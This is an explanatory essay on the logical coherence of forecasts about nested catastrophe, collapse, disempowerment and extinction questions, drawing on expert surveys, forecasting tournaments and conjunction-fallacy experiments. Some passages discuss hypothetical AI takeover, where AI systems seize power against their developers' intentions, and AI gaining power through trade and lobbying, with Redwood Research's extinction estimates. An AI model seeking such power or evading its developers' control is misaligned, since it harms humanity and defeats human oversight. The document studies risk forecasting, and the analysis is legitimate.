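# Coherence of forecasts across nested questions about catastrophe, collapse, disempowerment and extinction

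## Questions about catastrophe at several levels of severity

Nested severity questions are about disasters of increasing severity, where each worse event also counts as the milder ones. If everyone dies, a tenth of humanity has died as well, so extinction cannot be more probable than the death of at least a tenth of humanity. Researchers put such questions to AI scientists, expert panels and experienced forecasters because they want to know how likely the worst outcomes are and cannot measure it directly. The respondents sometimes give a worse event a higher probability than a milder one that includes it, which is logically inconsistent.

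*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) contains a well-known example, from an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5%. Another 661 answered a version of the question that specified a cause, estimating the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would lead to the same outcome. Their median was 10%.

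The figure for extinction through loss of control was twice the figure for extinction from advances in AI generally, though it should be no larger. Any world in which people lose control of an advanced AI and die out because of it is also a world in which an advance in AI led to extinction. The general question also covers other routes, such as a war with AI-designed weapons that stay under their owners' control. Each researcher saw only one wording, so nobody gave both figures.

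### Why forecasters answer more than the extinction question

Forecasting research depends on scoring the probabilities forecasters give against what actually happens. One common measure is the Brier score. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) uses a version equal to 2 × (1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gave rain an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it rains and 1.28 if it stays dry. Over many questions, these scores separate good forecasters from poor ones, and researchers call someone a superforecaster if their record in earlier tournaments was unusually accurate.

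Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for extinction, for two reasons. A question about the year 2100 stays open for about 75 years, and if humanity does go extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. A user of the forecasting platform Metaculus once half-jokingly concluded that the best strategy is to enter the lowest possible probability, since only survivors collect points.

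Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe the difficulty as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions that resolve soon and cleanly tend to have doubtful relevance to the end of the world, while clearly relevant questions may take decades to resolve. They recommend a portfolio of both kinds, with milder and earlier events serving as warning indicators. The indicators in a good set correlate strongly with the long-run disaster but weakly with each other, so each one adds information.

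To tie near events to far ones they use a conditional tree. It runs on conditional probabilities, a conditional probability being the probability of one event supposing that another happens. In their illustration, AI systems have a 50% chance of scoring above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. If they do, world economic growth has a 45% chance of passing 15% a year by 2045; if they do not, the chance is 10%. The probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070 then depends on the path:

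| Programming by 2030 | Growth by 2045 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Fast (45%) | 20% |
| Strong | Slow (55%) | 8% |
| Weak | Fast (10%) | 5% |
| Weak | Slow (90%) | 1% |

Weighting each path by its probability gives 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4% if programming is strong, and 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 1% = 1.4% if it is weak. The two halves are equally likely, so the overall estimate is 7.4%. The programming question resolves in 2030, and the estimate for 2070 should then move to 13.4% or 1.4%, four decades before anyone can score it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock contrast this tree with a useless one that starts with whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series. The later probabilities are the same whether or not the team wins, so nobody learns anything about AI from the result.

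Asking about several levels of severity also shows how likely forecasters think a disaster is to escalate. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) asked participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford for the chance that various disasters would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The medians were 60%, 5% and 0.05% for the worst natural pandemic, and 10%, 5% and 5% for superintelligent AI. When one event lies inside another, dividing the narrower probability by the wider gives the conditional probability of the worse outcome. On these figures, a natural pandemic that kills a billion people has a 1% chance of killing everyone (0.05 ÷ 5), and an AI that kills a billion people is certain to kill everyone (5 ÷ 5). The survey was informal, and dividing one group median by another is imprecise because the median respondent may differ between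 questions. Still, participants evidently thought a pandemic disaster was more likely than an AI disaster but much less likely to end in extinction, and the extinction estimates alone would not have shown the first of these views.

It is not yet known how far skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with superforecasters and subject experts, used a stopgap for questions about the years after 2030. Hadshar explains that the organisers rewarded participants for predicting other forecasters' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. This gives quick feedback, but only about opinion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants who took AI risk most seriously made particularly extreme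 long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, so people's near-term answers may be a poor guide to their long-range beliefs. The organisers describe plans for a better test in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* As the questions for 2030 resolve, they plan to check whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views of long-term risk.

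### What counts as a catastrophe

Each team sets its own severity thresholds. The lowest one here comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers the May and June 2026 round, defines a major harm event as one that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The study's highest severity level, "catastrophic", means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss.

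At the most severe level, the philosopher Toby Ord counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe, whether or not people survive it. Staff of the Forecasting Research Institute wanted a similar definition for a later project, but struggled to find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia", so they used extinction and unrecoverable collapse instead. A permanent worldwide dictatorship with a large population and a working economy would meet Ord's definition but probably not theirs.

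The death counts below assume a world population of about 8.3 billion.

| Level | What counts | Deaths | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major AI harm | An AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 50, or none | Forecasting Research Institute, for LEAP |
| "Catastrophic" harm | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization | 1 million, or none | Saeri and colleagues |
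| Catastrophe | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 830 million | XPT and LEAP |
| Near-extinction | Population falls at least 10% within 5 years and at least 95% within 25 | 7.9 billion or more | Metaculus |
| Extinction, tournament version | Fewer than 5,000 people left | Nearly all | XPT |
| Extinction | No humans left | All | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Humans die out, or lose control of their future for good | All, or possibly none | Grace and colleagues |
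| Unrecoverable collapse | A ruined economy or a tiny population, with no recovery | Unspecified | Forecasting Research Institute, beside extinction |
| Existential catastrophe | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | All, or possibly none | Ord |

The same word can therefore describe very different events. A loss of $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause, is enough for the mildest level in LEAP and for the most severe level in the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

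Small differences in counting also matter. The XPT and LEAP count deaths, while Metaculus counts the net fall in population, so births offset some of the deaths. At the present rate of roughly 130 million births a year, a world in which 10% of people died over five years might shrink by only about 2%. This would meet LEAP's definition of a catastrophe but fall far short of Metaculus's.

Some of the levels are also not nested. Humanity could be permanently disempowered without anyone dying, so disempowerment is not a subset of "over 10% of humanity dies", and its estimated probability can coherently be higher. Nesting also depends on cause and deadline. A catastrophe by 2050 is also a catastrophe by 2100, and a catastrophe from AI is also a catastrophe from any cause, so the narrower event in each case cannot be more probable than the broader one. LEAP's median expert followed this rule, giving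 a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and a 15% chance of one from any cause, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030.

### Odds, medians and means

Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. For rare events the ratio is easier to grasp than the percentage. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.0001% chance of causing extinction by 2030, and the median AI expert gave it 0.02%. Both percentages look like zero, but they mean one chance in a million and one in 5,000, a two-hundredfold disagreement. The format can also change people's answers. Grace and colleagues cite a related experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked. Those who saw example odds of rare events gave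 much lower figures.

To report a group's view, a researcher has to reduce many answers to one. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. The median is the middle answer, regardless of how far away the others are. If nine people answer 1% and one person answers 100%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10.9%.

Questions about extinction show this pattern. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, where AGI means artificial general intelligence, 70 forecasters had a median of 1% and a mean of 13.2% in October 2024. That mean could arise if about nine forecasters were nearly certain of extinction and the rest answered 1%. The general question of the 2023 survey had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of those answers ran from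 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers varied much less, with a median of 10.0% and a mean of 10.2%.

The choice between medians and means affects how large a contradiction looks. In the survey of AI researchers, the median for the loss-of-control question was double the median for the general question, but the means were much closer, at 19.4% and 16.2% respectively. Comparing the median of one question with the mean of another can create an apparent contradiction or hide a real one.

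### Coherence and accuracy

A set of estimates is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. A distribution divides 100% among outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to no catastrophe this century, 8% to a catastrophe short of near-extinction, 1.5% to near-extinction with some survivors, and 0.5% to extinction. Adding these shares from the most severe outcome up gives 0.5% for extinction, 2% for near-extinction or worse, and 10% for catastrophe or worse. The totals can never rise as the events grow more severe, because no share can be negative. The survey's two medians were 5% for an AI disaster of any kind and 10% for one through loss of control. A single person who gave both estimates would have to assign −5% to all the other routes.

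A set of estimates violates coherence if no probability distribution could produce it. Such violations also occur outside severity scales. In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues mention people who rate war in the next three years as less likely than war in each individual year, or war anywhere as less likely than war in each individual region. They argue that checking for such errors is especially valuable when evidence of accuracy is hard to get, as it is for extreme events with probabilities near zero.

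Coherence is a much weaker property than accuracy, though. A forecaster who in 2010 gave a 90% chance of catastrophe by 2020, 80% of near-extinction and 70% of extinction would have been coherent, but their Brier score on the catastrophe question alone would have been 1.62, where 2 is the worst possible. A second forecaster who gave 0.2% for catastrophe and 0.3% for extinction would have been incoherent but scored almost perfectly on both questions. Coherence is also easy to achieve, since a person can do it by answering 50% to every question on the scale.

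Two groups can each give coherent forecasts and still disagree widely. The XPT's superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.13% for a catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction from AI by the same date. Its AI experts gave medians of 12% and 3%. Both groups gave extinction the lower probability, as coherence requires, but their extinction medians differ nearly eightfold, and no coherence check can determine which is closer to the truth. When forecasts are incoherent, we can tell without waiting for 2100 that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but not which one.

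## The logical rules and where they stop applying

Every catastrophe ends either in extinction or with some people still alive. Probabilities of outcomes that exclude each other add up, so, writing P(X) for the probability of X,

P(catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(catastrophe with survivors)

The probability of a catastrophe with survivors cannot be negative, so P(extinction) ≤ P(catastrophe). A forecaster who answers 6% for catastrophe and 2% for extinction implies a 4% chance of a catastrophe with survivors. The rule applies only if every extinction counts as a catastrophe, which depends on the definitions, and some pairs of events that look nested are not.

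Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, sort such rules into two kinds, using weather forecasts as examples. Some rules are equations. The chances of warm rain and cold rain must add up to the chance of rain, so any two of these numbers determine the third. Other rules only set limits, because no probability can be below 0 or above 1. If warm weather has a 70% chance and rain a 60% chance, warm rain must have at least a 30% chance, or the chance of "warm or rainy" would exceed 100%. Both kinds of rule apply to questions about the severity of a catastrophe.

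### Deadlines and causes

For deadlines, the rule is P(by 2050) ≤ P(by 2100), and the difference is the probability that the event first happens between the two dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert forecast for a catastrophe caused by AI, assuming rapid AI progress, was 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. A person who held all three views would give a 5% chance to a first catastrophe between 2050 and 2100. If 2050 passed without one, that chance would rise slightly to 5 ÷ 95 = 5.3%, because the 5% chance of an earlier catastrophe would have been ruled out.

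The same rule applies to causes: P(caused by AI) ≤ P(from any cause). This holds under any definition of "caused", as long as the wider question includes AI disasters. A question about natural disasters does not include them, so a forecaster can coherently assign a higher probability to AI disasters than to natural ones.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, nuclear war 5% and pandemics 4%. The chance of at least one of the three is then somewhere between 10% and 19%, by the rule

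largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities

The probability of at least one catastrophe depends on how much the three dangers overlap. It is 10% if the nuclear and pandemic catastrophes happen only in worlds that also have an AI catastrophe, 19% if no world has more than one, and 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.96) = 17.9% if the dangers are independent. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (Gilio and Sanfilippo, 2018) discusses the general limits on overlap, known as the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. Two events with probabilities x and y happen together with a probability of at least x + y − 1, or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of x and y. For dangers of a few percent each, the lower limit is zero, so logic alone leaves the forecaster a lot of freedom.

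The upper limit in the rule for several causes applies only if the list of causes is complete. The XPT asked for total risk separately from the individual causes, and Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for both. For a catastrophe by 2100, the medians were 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.13% from AI, 1% from natural pathogens, 0.8% from engineered pathogens and 0.05% from non-human causes such as asteroids. These add up to 7.98%, while the median for the total was 9.05%. For extinction, the named causes add up to only 0.47%, while the median for the total was 1%. A single forecaster with these extinction figures would be coherent, but would have to believe that unlisted dangers are more likely than AI to end humanity (0.53% against 0.38%).

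The same check works on one person's reasoning. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates how likely human extinction is after a takeover, meaning that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. It gives a 15% chance of extinction through the AI's industrial expansion and a 4% chance through an active motive to harm people. In the 85% of cases where industrial expansion does not kill everyone, the takeover itself has a 5% chance of doing so, which adds about 4%. The three routes sum to roughly 23%, slightly under the overall estimate of about 25%. Rounding could easily explain the gap, since the notes describe the numbers as low-effort guesses. Other routes could also contribute, because the notes list only the main ones.

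One event can also have several causes. If terrorists use an AI system to design a virus, the resulting pandemic counts under both AI and engineered pathogens. Some LEAP respondents argued that AI is becoming so involved in other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Someone with this view could coherently attribute 90% of all catastrophic risk to AI, 40% to pathogens and 30% to war, even though the shares add up to 160%.

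### Multiplying probabilities

A forecaster can also reach extinction in two steps, by estimating the chance of a catastrophe and then the chance that it kills everyone. With a vertical bar for "given", the rule is

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction | catastrophe)

If a catastrophe has a 20% chance, and 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction, then extinction has a 6% chance.

A betting argument shows why any other figure is a contradiction. Gilio and Sanfilippo follow the mathematician Bruno de Finetti in treating a conditional probability as the fair price of a bet that both sides cancel if the condition fails. A forecaster who puts P(extinction | catastrophe) at 30% should be willing to buy or sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe ends in extinction and nothing if it leaves survivors. If there is no catastrophe, the buyer gets the $30 back. Estimates are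 coherent if no combination of bets at the forecaster's own prices guarantees a loss.

Now suppose the forecaster gives 20% for catastrophe and 30% for extinction given catastrophe, but 10% for extinction instead of 6%. A bookmaker can make three trades with this person. The bookmaker buys the conditional ticket for $30, sells a ticket that pays $30 if no catastrophe happens for $24 (80% of $30), and sells a ticket that pays $100 on extinction for $10. The bookmaker has taken in $4 more than the tickets cost, and afterwards the payments cancel out whatever happens:

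| Bookmaker's trade | No catastrophe | Catastrophe with survivors | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought the conditional ticket | +$30 | $0 | +$100 |
| Sold the no-catastrophe ticket | −$30 | $0 | $0 |
| Sold the extinction ticket | $0 | $0 | −$100 |
| Total | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The forecaster is therefore certain to lose $4. The imaginary bets also allow a forecaster who gives catastrophe a 0% chance to say how likely one would be to kill everyone, even though dividing the probabilities would give 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

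The simple product works because extinction cannot happen without a catastrophe. If the second event can happen without the first, the formula needs another term. For disempowerment it is

P(disempowerment) = P(catastrophe) × P(disempowerment | catastrophe) + P(no catastrophe) × P(disempowerment | no catastrophe)

If a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance, and disempowerment a 30% chance if catastrophe occurs and a 5% chance if it doesn't, the total probability of disempowerment is 3% + 4.5% = 7.5%. Counting only the catastrophe branch would leave out the 4.5%, which is more than half the total.

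Metaculus asks forecasters for the probability that humans go extinct within 20 years of the population falling below 400 million, assuming it falls that far by 2100. An older copy of the page shows a forecast of 30% from 36 forecasters, with a range of 6.5% to 60%. Someone who accepts the 30% and sees a 2% chance of the population falling that far by 2100 should give a 0.6% chance that it does and that extinction follows within 20 years. This is not the chance of extinction by 2100, because the 20-year limit starts when the population falls below 400 million. If that happened in 2095, extinction in 2110 would still count. If it happened in 2040, extinction in 2080 would be too late to count.

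### Which levels are nested

A fall to under 5,000 people by 2100, the XPT's version of extinction, must include a catastrophe, the death of over 10% of humanity within five years. A population could in principle dwindle that far without one, but at a steady loss of 10% every five years it would take about 680 years. If there were no catastrophe, at least 90% of the people alive at the start of each five-year period would survive to its end, and births could only add to that number. Sixteen such periods cover the years from 2022, when the tournament took place, to 2100, so at least 0.9¹⁶ = 18.5% of the population would remain, or about 1.5 billion of the original 8 billion.

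A similar calculation places near-extinction between the two. If the population fell by less than 95% in each of three consecutive 25-year periods, more than 0.05³ of it would remain, which is one million people out of 8 billion. So humanity can't fall below 5,000 in 75 years without losing at least 95% of its population in one of those periods. That period must include a five-year loss of more than 10%, since five consecutive losses of 10% would leave 59% of the population.

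These results depend on the deadline. Extinction by 2200 would still require a catastrophe, but extinction by the year 3000 could result from a slow decline without one. With no deadline, asking about extinction is not useful. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity is certain to die out eventually, if only when the universe can no longer support life. She concludes that only early extinction is catastrophic. If neither question had a time limit, a forecaster could therefore give extinction a probability of 100% and existential catastrophe 10% without contradiction.

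Permanent disempowerment is separate from the ordering of death-toll levels, because it can happen without killing anyone. For example, AI systems could acquire most of the world's wealth and political power through trade and lobbying. Mass death doesn't imply disempowerment either, because a pandemic could kill a third of humanity and leave the survivors in charge of their own future. A forecaster can therefore coherently give 20% to disempowerment and 5% to catastrophe, or the reverse.

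The same goes for economic collapse. Between 1929 and 1933 output in the United States fell by more than a quarter, but nothing close to a tenth of the population died. Much more extreme definitions are harder to separate from mass death. If collapse means world output below $1 trillion a year, about 1% of its 2022 level, a population of 8 billion would have $125 each, and it is hard to see how so many people could live on that. But if the population had shrunk by 10% every five years to 1.5 billion, the same output would come to about $675 each, not far from the level in the poorest countries today. Collapse would then have happened without a catastrophe in any five-year period. A forecaster may well think this route very unlikely and give the two events nearly the same probability, but the probability of collapse does not logically have to be the lower one.

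Questions often combine extinction with disempowerment, and the arithmetic depends on what "disempowerment" means. If it applies only to survivors, no world can have both outcomes, and

P(extinction or disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment)

Suppose a forecaster gives AI takeover a 12% chance and accepts Redwood Research's estimate that a quarter of takeovers end in extinction. Leaving aside other causes, this means 3% for extinction and 9% for disempowerment with survivors, which add up to 12%. If disempowerment instead includes every loss of control, even one that later kills everyone, its probability is 12%, and adding the 3% would count the extinction outcomes twice.

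### Apparent violations that a second reading removes

Some pairs of answers look impossible only because the questions are about different events than they seem to be. The word "causing" can create this confusion. "The probability of a shark bite causing death" can naturally be read as the share of bites that are fatal, but it can also mean the far smaller probability that a person gets bitten and dies of it.

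The loss-of-control question in the survey by Grace and colleagues has the same grammar, since it asks about human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment. It is meant to ask for the chance that people lose control and that this leads to extinction or disempowerment, but respondents could instead take the loss of control as given and estimate only the chance of what follows. If a researcher gives loss of control a 40% chance, thinks it would lead to extinction or disempowerment 10% of the time, and adds one percentage point for other routes involving AI, their answer to the general question is 0.40 × 10% + 1% = 5%. Their answer to the loss-of-control question should be 4%, but if they read it conditionally they will say 10%. Their two answers would then match the survey's medians even though their beliefs are coherent.

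That doesn't show that respondents read the question this way. One reason to doubt it is that permanently losing control of advanced AI already comes close to disempowerment, so a conditional answer should arguably be far above 10%. The explanation is more plausible for respondents who imagined more limited failures, such as a single system that its operators cannot switch off. We can't tell from an answer of 10% alone whether a respondent made a reasoning error or read the question differently.

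Other questions state their condition openly, but people comparing the answers may overlook it. In a survey after the XPT, the organisers told participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. Hadshar reports superforecaster medians of 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. In the main tournament, the superforecasters had given AI a 2.13% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. The 3% figure for extinction assumes AGI and allows another hundred years, and either difference could explain why it is higher than the figure for catastrophe. A proper comparison would need a catastrophe question with the same assumption and the same deadline.

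As in a conditional tree, an answer without any assumption averages over the possible conditions, so a forecaster's conditional figure can be higher than their overall figure without contradicting it. But the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance of extinction given AGI cannot be greater than the overall chance of extinction. Among the superforecasters who answered both surveys, the median for AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.225% without any assumption and 1% with AGI by 2070. If one person held both views about the same kind of extinction, they could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 0.225% ÷ 1% = 22.5%. Even this limit is uncertain because the questions were worded differently. The main question was about extinction caused by AI and counted a fall in population to under 5,000 as extinction, whereas the later one used the phrase "human extinction" without specifying a cause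 or defining the term.

Changing the condition can raise or lower a forecast. In the same survey, the experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 6% given AGI and 3% given transformative AI, which was defined by a jump in world output to more than 115% of the previous yearly record. These two answers are coherent, because no logical rule determines which of two different conditions should make extinction more likely.

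Deadlines cause confusion mainly when people compare forecasts from separate sources. Hadshar's comparison table includes a Metaculus forecast of 3.99% for an AI catastrophe by 2100. It also includes an estimate of 5.8%, derived from figures published by the grantmaker Future Fund, for humanity going extinct or losing much of its potential by 2070 because people lose control of AGI. These figures don't violate the logical rules, even though the seemingly worse outcome has the earlier deadline and the higher number, because they come from different people and humanity can lose its potential without mass death.

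"Extinction" has several meanings. The tournament's definition, fewer than 5,000 people left, includes literal extinction, so P(no humans left) ≤ P(fewer than 5,000 left). The Metaculus question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses the same threshold, and a copy of the page shows a 2% forecast from 76 forecasters. A forecaster who gave 2% could coherently give literal extinction 1.5%. Small remnants were relevant to the tournament's forecasts because, as members of one XPT team noted, uncontacted tribes alone are thought to number about ten thousand people, and they don't depend on the wider civilization. If AI killed everyone except 3,000 islanders, humanity would be extinct by the tournament's definition but not by the literal one.

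Redwood Research's estimate uses yet another definition of extinction. Every human must be dead within 300 years of the takeover, with no exception for the last 5,000 survivors. But "dead" includes people an AI has rewired against their will until they are effectively someone else, and people whose minds it has uploaded without their consent. It does not include people who freely choose to become something no longer human. Redwood Research's event and the XPT's therefore overlap, but either can happen without the other. Multiplying the 25% by a probability of takeover estimates the probability of Redwood Research's event, and the result should not be used to answer a question about the XPT's.

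Respondents may also treat severity levels as separate categories. Someone asked about a disaster that kills a billion people might leave out disasters that kill everyone. A person who expects any AI disaster to kill everyone could then answer 1% for a billion deaths and 5% for extinction. These answers are coherent as probabilities of separate outcomes, and the probability of at least a billion deaths is their sum, 6%. Asking about "at least a billion deaths" rules out this reading. Disempowerment of survivors, however, is a separate outcome from extinction, so a forecaster can coherently give it 2% and extinction 30%.

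### What medians and means can prove

Researchers usually publish figures for groups, and a group does not have beliefs in the way a person does. But if the same people answered both questions and each was coherent, the group's median for extinction cannot exceed its median for catastrophe. At least half the group gave catastrophe a probability no higher than the median, and each of these people gave extinction the same probability or a lower one. At least half the extinction answers are therefore no higher than the catastrophe median.

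Means preserve more of the logical rules than medians do. Hess and Levine show that the coherent sets of estimates for given events form a convex shape, so the average of any two coherent sets is also coherent. The mean of many coherent forecasters therefore satisfies the addition rules as well as the ordering rules. If a single group's medians or means are in the wrong order, at least one member must have given incoherent answers.

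The reverse does not hold. In the following invented group, four of the five forecasters say that extinction is more likely than catastrophe:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 3% |
| B | 4% | 5% |
| C | 6% | 7% |
| D | 8% | 9% |
| E | 10% | 0% |
| Median | 6% | 5% |
| Mean | 6% | 4.8% |

Both summary rows look coherent because the answers of E, who thinks extinction is impossible, are enough to put the group's figures in the right order. The summaries can therefore hide violations, so a researcher who wants to study how common they are needs each person's answers.

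If separate samples answer the two questions, an inversion might be due to chance. People tend to give round numbers, so a median may jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. Suppose that, on both questions, 52% of the population would say 5% and 48% would say 10%. In random samples of 151 people each, there is about a one-in-five chance that the narrower question gets a median of 10% and the wider one a median of 5%. With 1,511 people in each sample, the chance drops to about 6%. An inversion between large samples is therefore better evidence of a real difference in the answers, but it still doesn't show that any one person believes both numbers.

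Even within one group, the median forecast for a total need not equal the sum of the medians for its parts. Suppose one forecaster sees a 10% chance of a catastrophe from AI and none from other causes, a second sees a 10% chance of one from pandemics and none from other causes, and a third sees no chance of any catastrophe. The median is 0% for AI and 0% for pandemics, but 10% for a catastrophe of either kind. This is another possible reason why the XPT's total for extinction was about double the sum of its named causes, though some of the gap may also reflect dangers that were not on the list. The medians alone are not enough to determine how much is due to each, especially since the pathogen figures came from the later survey, which not everyone answered.

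Multiplication is no safer. Here are three coherent forecasters who disagree about where the danger lies:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction given catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Mean | 10.3% | 20.3% | 0.57% |

Multiplying the median forecast for catastrophe by the median for extinction given catastrophe gives 1%, twice the median forecast for extinction. The mismatch is larger with means, where 10.3% × 20.3% is 2.1%, almost four times the mean extinction forecast of 0.57%. The mean forecasts for catastrophe and extinction are coherent together, but they imply a conditional probability of 0.57 ÷ 10.3, or about 5.5%. This figure gives more weight to forecasters who think a catastrophe is likely, so C's 50% counts for very little. The simple average of the conditional answers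 weights all three forecasters equally and is 20.3%.

A group's median also depends on who is in it. The 88 superforecasters in the XPT had a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, but the 78 who also completed the later survey had a median of 0.225%. Hadshar compares the conditional answer of 1% with the median for these 78, and the conditional answer is more than four times as high. It would be less than three times as high as the median for all 88, and part of that difference would come from who had dropped out.

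For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute divided each respondent's figure for AI catastrophe by the same person's figure for catastrophe from any cause, then took the median of these ratios. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. In the rapid case, dividing the published medians of 10% and 15% also gives 67%, but the rules of probability don't guarantee that the two methods agree.

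## Controlled experiments on why a part is rated likelier than the whole

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, describe an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts from companies, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended, both in 1983. The average answer was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension, even though the second event is only one way the first could happen.

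These averages are geometric means, which multiply n answers and take the nth root, so that a few high answers don't dominate. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia similar questions. Half estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their geometric mean was 2.2%. The others estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their geometric mean was 3.1%. The flood questions have the same structure as the general and loss-of-control wordings in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

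The forecasters' error was larger than the ratio of their two figures. Raising the probability of a diplomatic break from 0.14% to 0.47%, a factor of 3.4, would make the two figures consistent but leave no chance of a break without an invasion of Poland. A forecaster who thought an invasion accounted for half the risk of a break would need to raise that probability to 0.94%, 6.7 times the original.

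Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a named cause raises the estimate because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are. If an invasion has a 1% chance and would lead to a diplomatic break 30% of the time, the answer should be 0.3%, but on this account people think of the 30% first and estimate too high. In one test, 115 students were asked about a man picked at random from a health survey. They chose whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55, and 58% chose the second. The share fell to 29% when the second option instead said that he had had a heart attack and an unrelated man was over 55. The logic is the same in both versions, but age helps to explain the heart attack only in the first.

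The Istanbul result has a more charitable explanation. Reading about Poland reminded one group of a way the event could happen that the other group may not have considered, which gave the first group good reason to think the event more likely. On this view, the estimate for the wider event was too low because the second group had overlooked something, and no individual held contradictory beliefs. The heart-attack question is harder to explain this way, because each student saw both statements and chose between them.

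People rank probabilities much more accurately when the events lie on a single numerical scale. Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 Stanford students to rank predictions about a college runner whose best time for the mile was 4 minutes 6 seconds. Nobody ranked a time under 4 minutes as more probable than a time under 4:06. But 76% ranked the combination of a fast second half and a mile under 4 minutes above at least one of its two parts. Questions about the death of 10% and 95% of humanity resemble the first comparison, so respondents who see them together should usually get the order right. Questions that add a cause or a story resemble the second comparison, which most of the students got wrong.

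### Whether respondents misread the question

Critics of these experiments argued that respondents may have answered a different question than the researchers intended. In everyday English, "and" can join two groups rather than name their overlap. For example, "we invited friends and colleagues" includes friends who are not colleagues. "Probability" can mean something like plausibility. Respondents might also take the plain event to exclude the detailed one, reading "suspension" as a suspension without an invasion. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this last reading can't explain the Istanbul result, because the people who estimated the plain event never saw the detailed one.

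Tversky and Kahneman tested the other readings with a bet that used neither word. A die with four green faces and two red ones is rolled 20 times, and the player wins $25 if a chosen sequence of colours turns up on successive rolls. The options included red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green in front. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one inside it. At any given point, the shorter one has a probability of 0.82% and the longer one has two-thirds of that, 0.55%. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, perhaps because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

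Tversky and Kahneman also asked physicians to rank lists of possible symptoms by probability. In direct comparisons, an average of 91% ranked a common symptom together with a rare one above the rare one alone. Afterward, 60 of 62 physicians confirmed that they had understood each symptom as one of several the patient might have. When Tversky and Kahneman discussed the error with another group of 24 physicians, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

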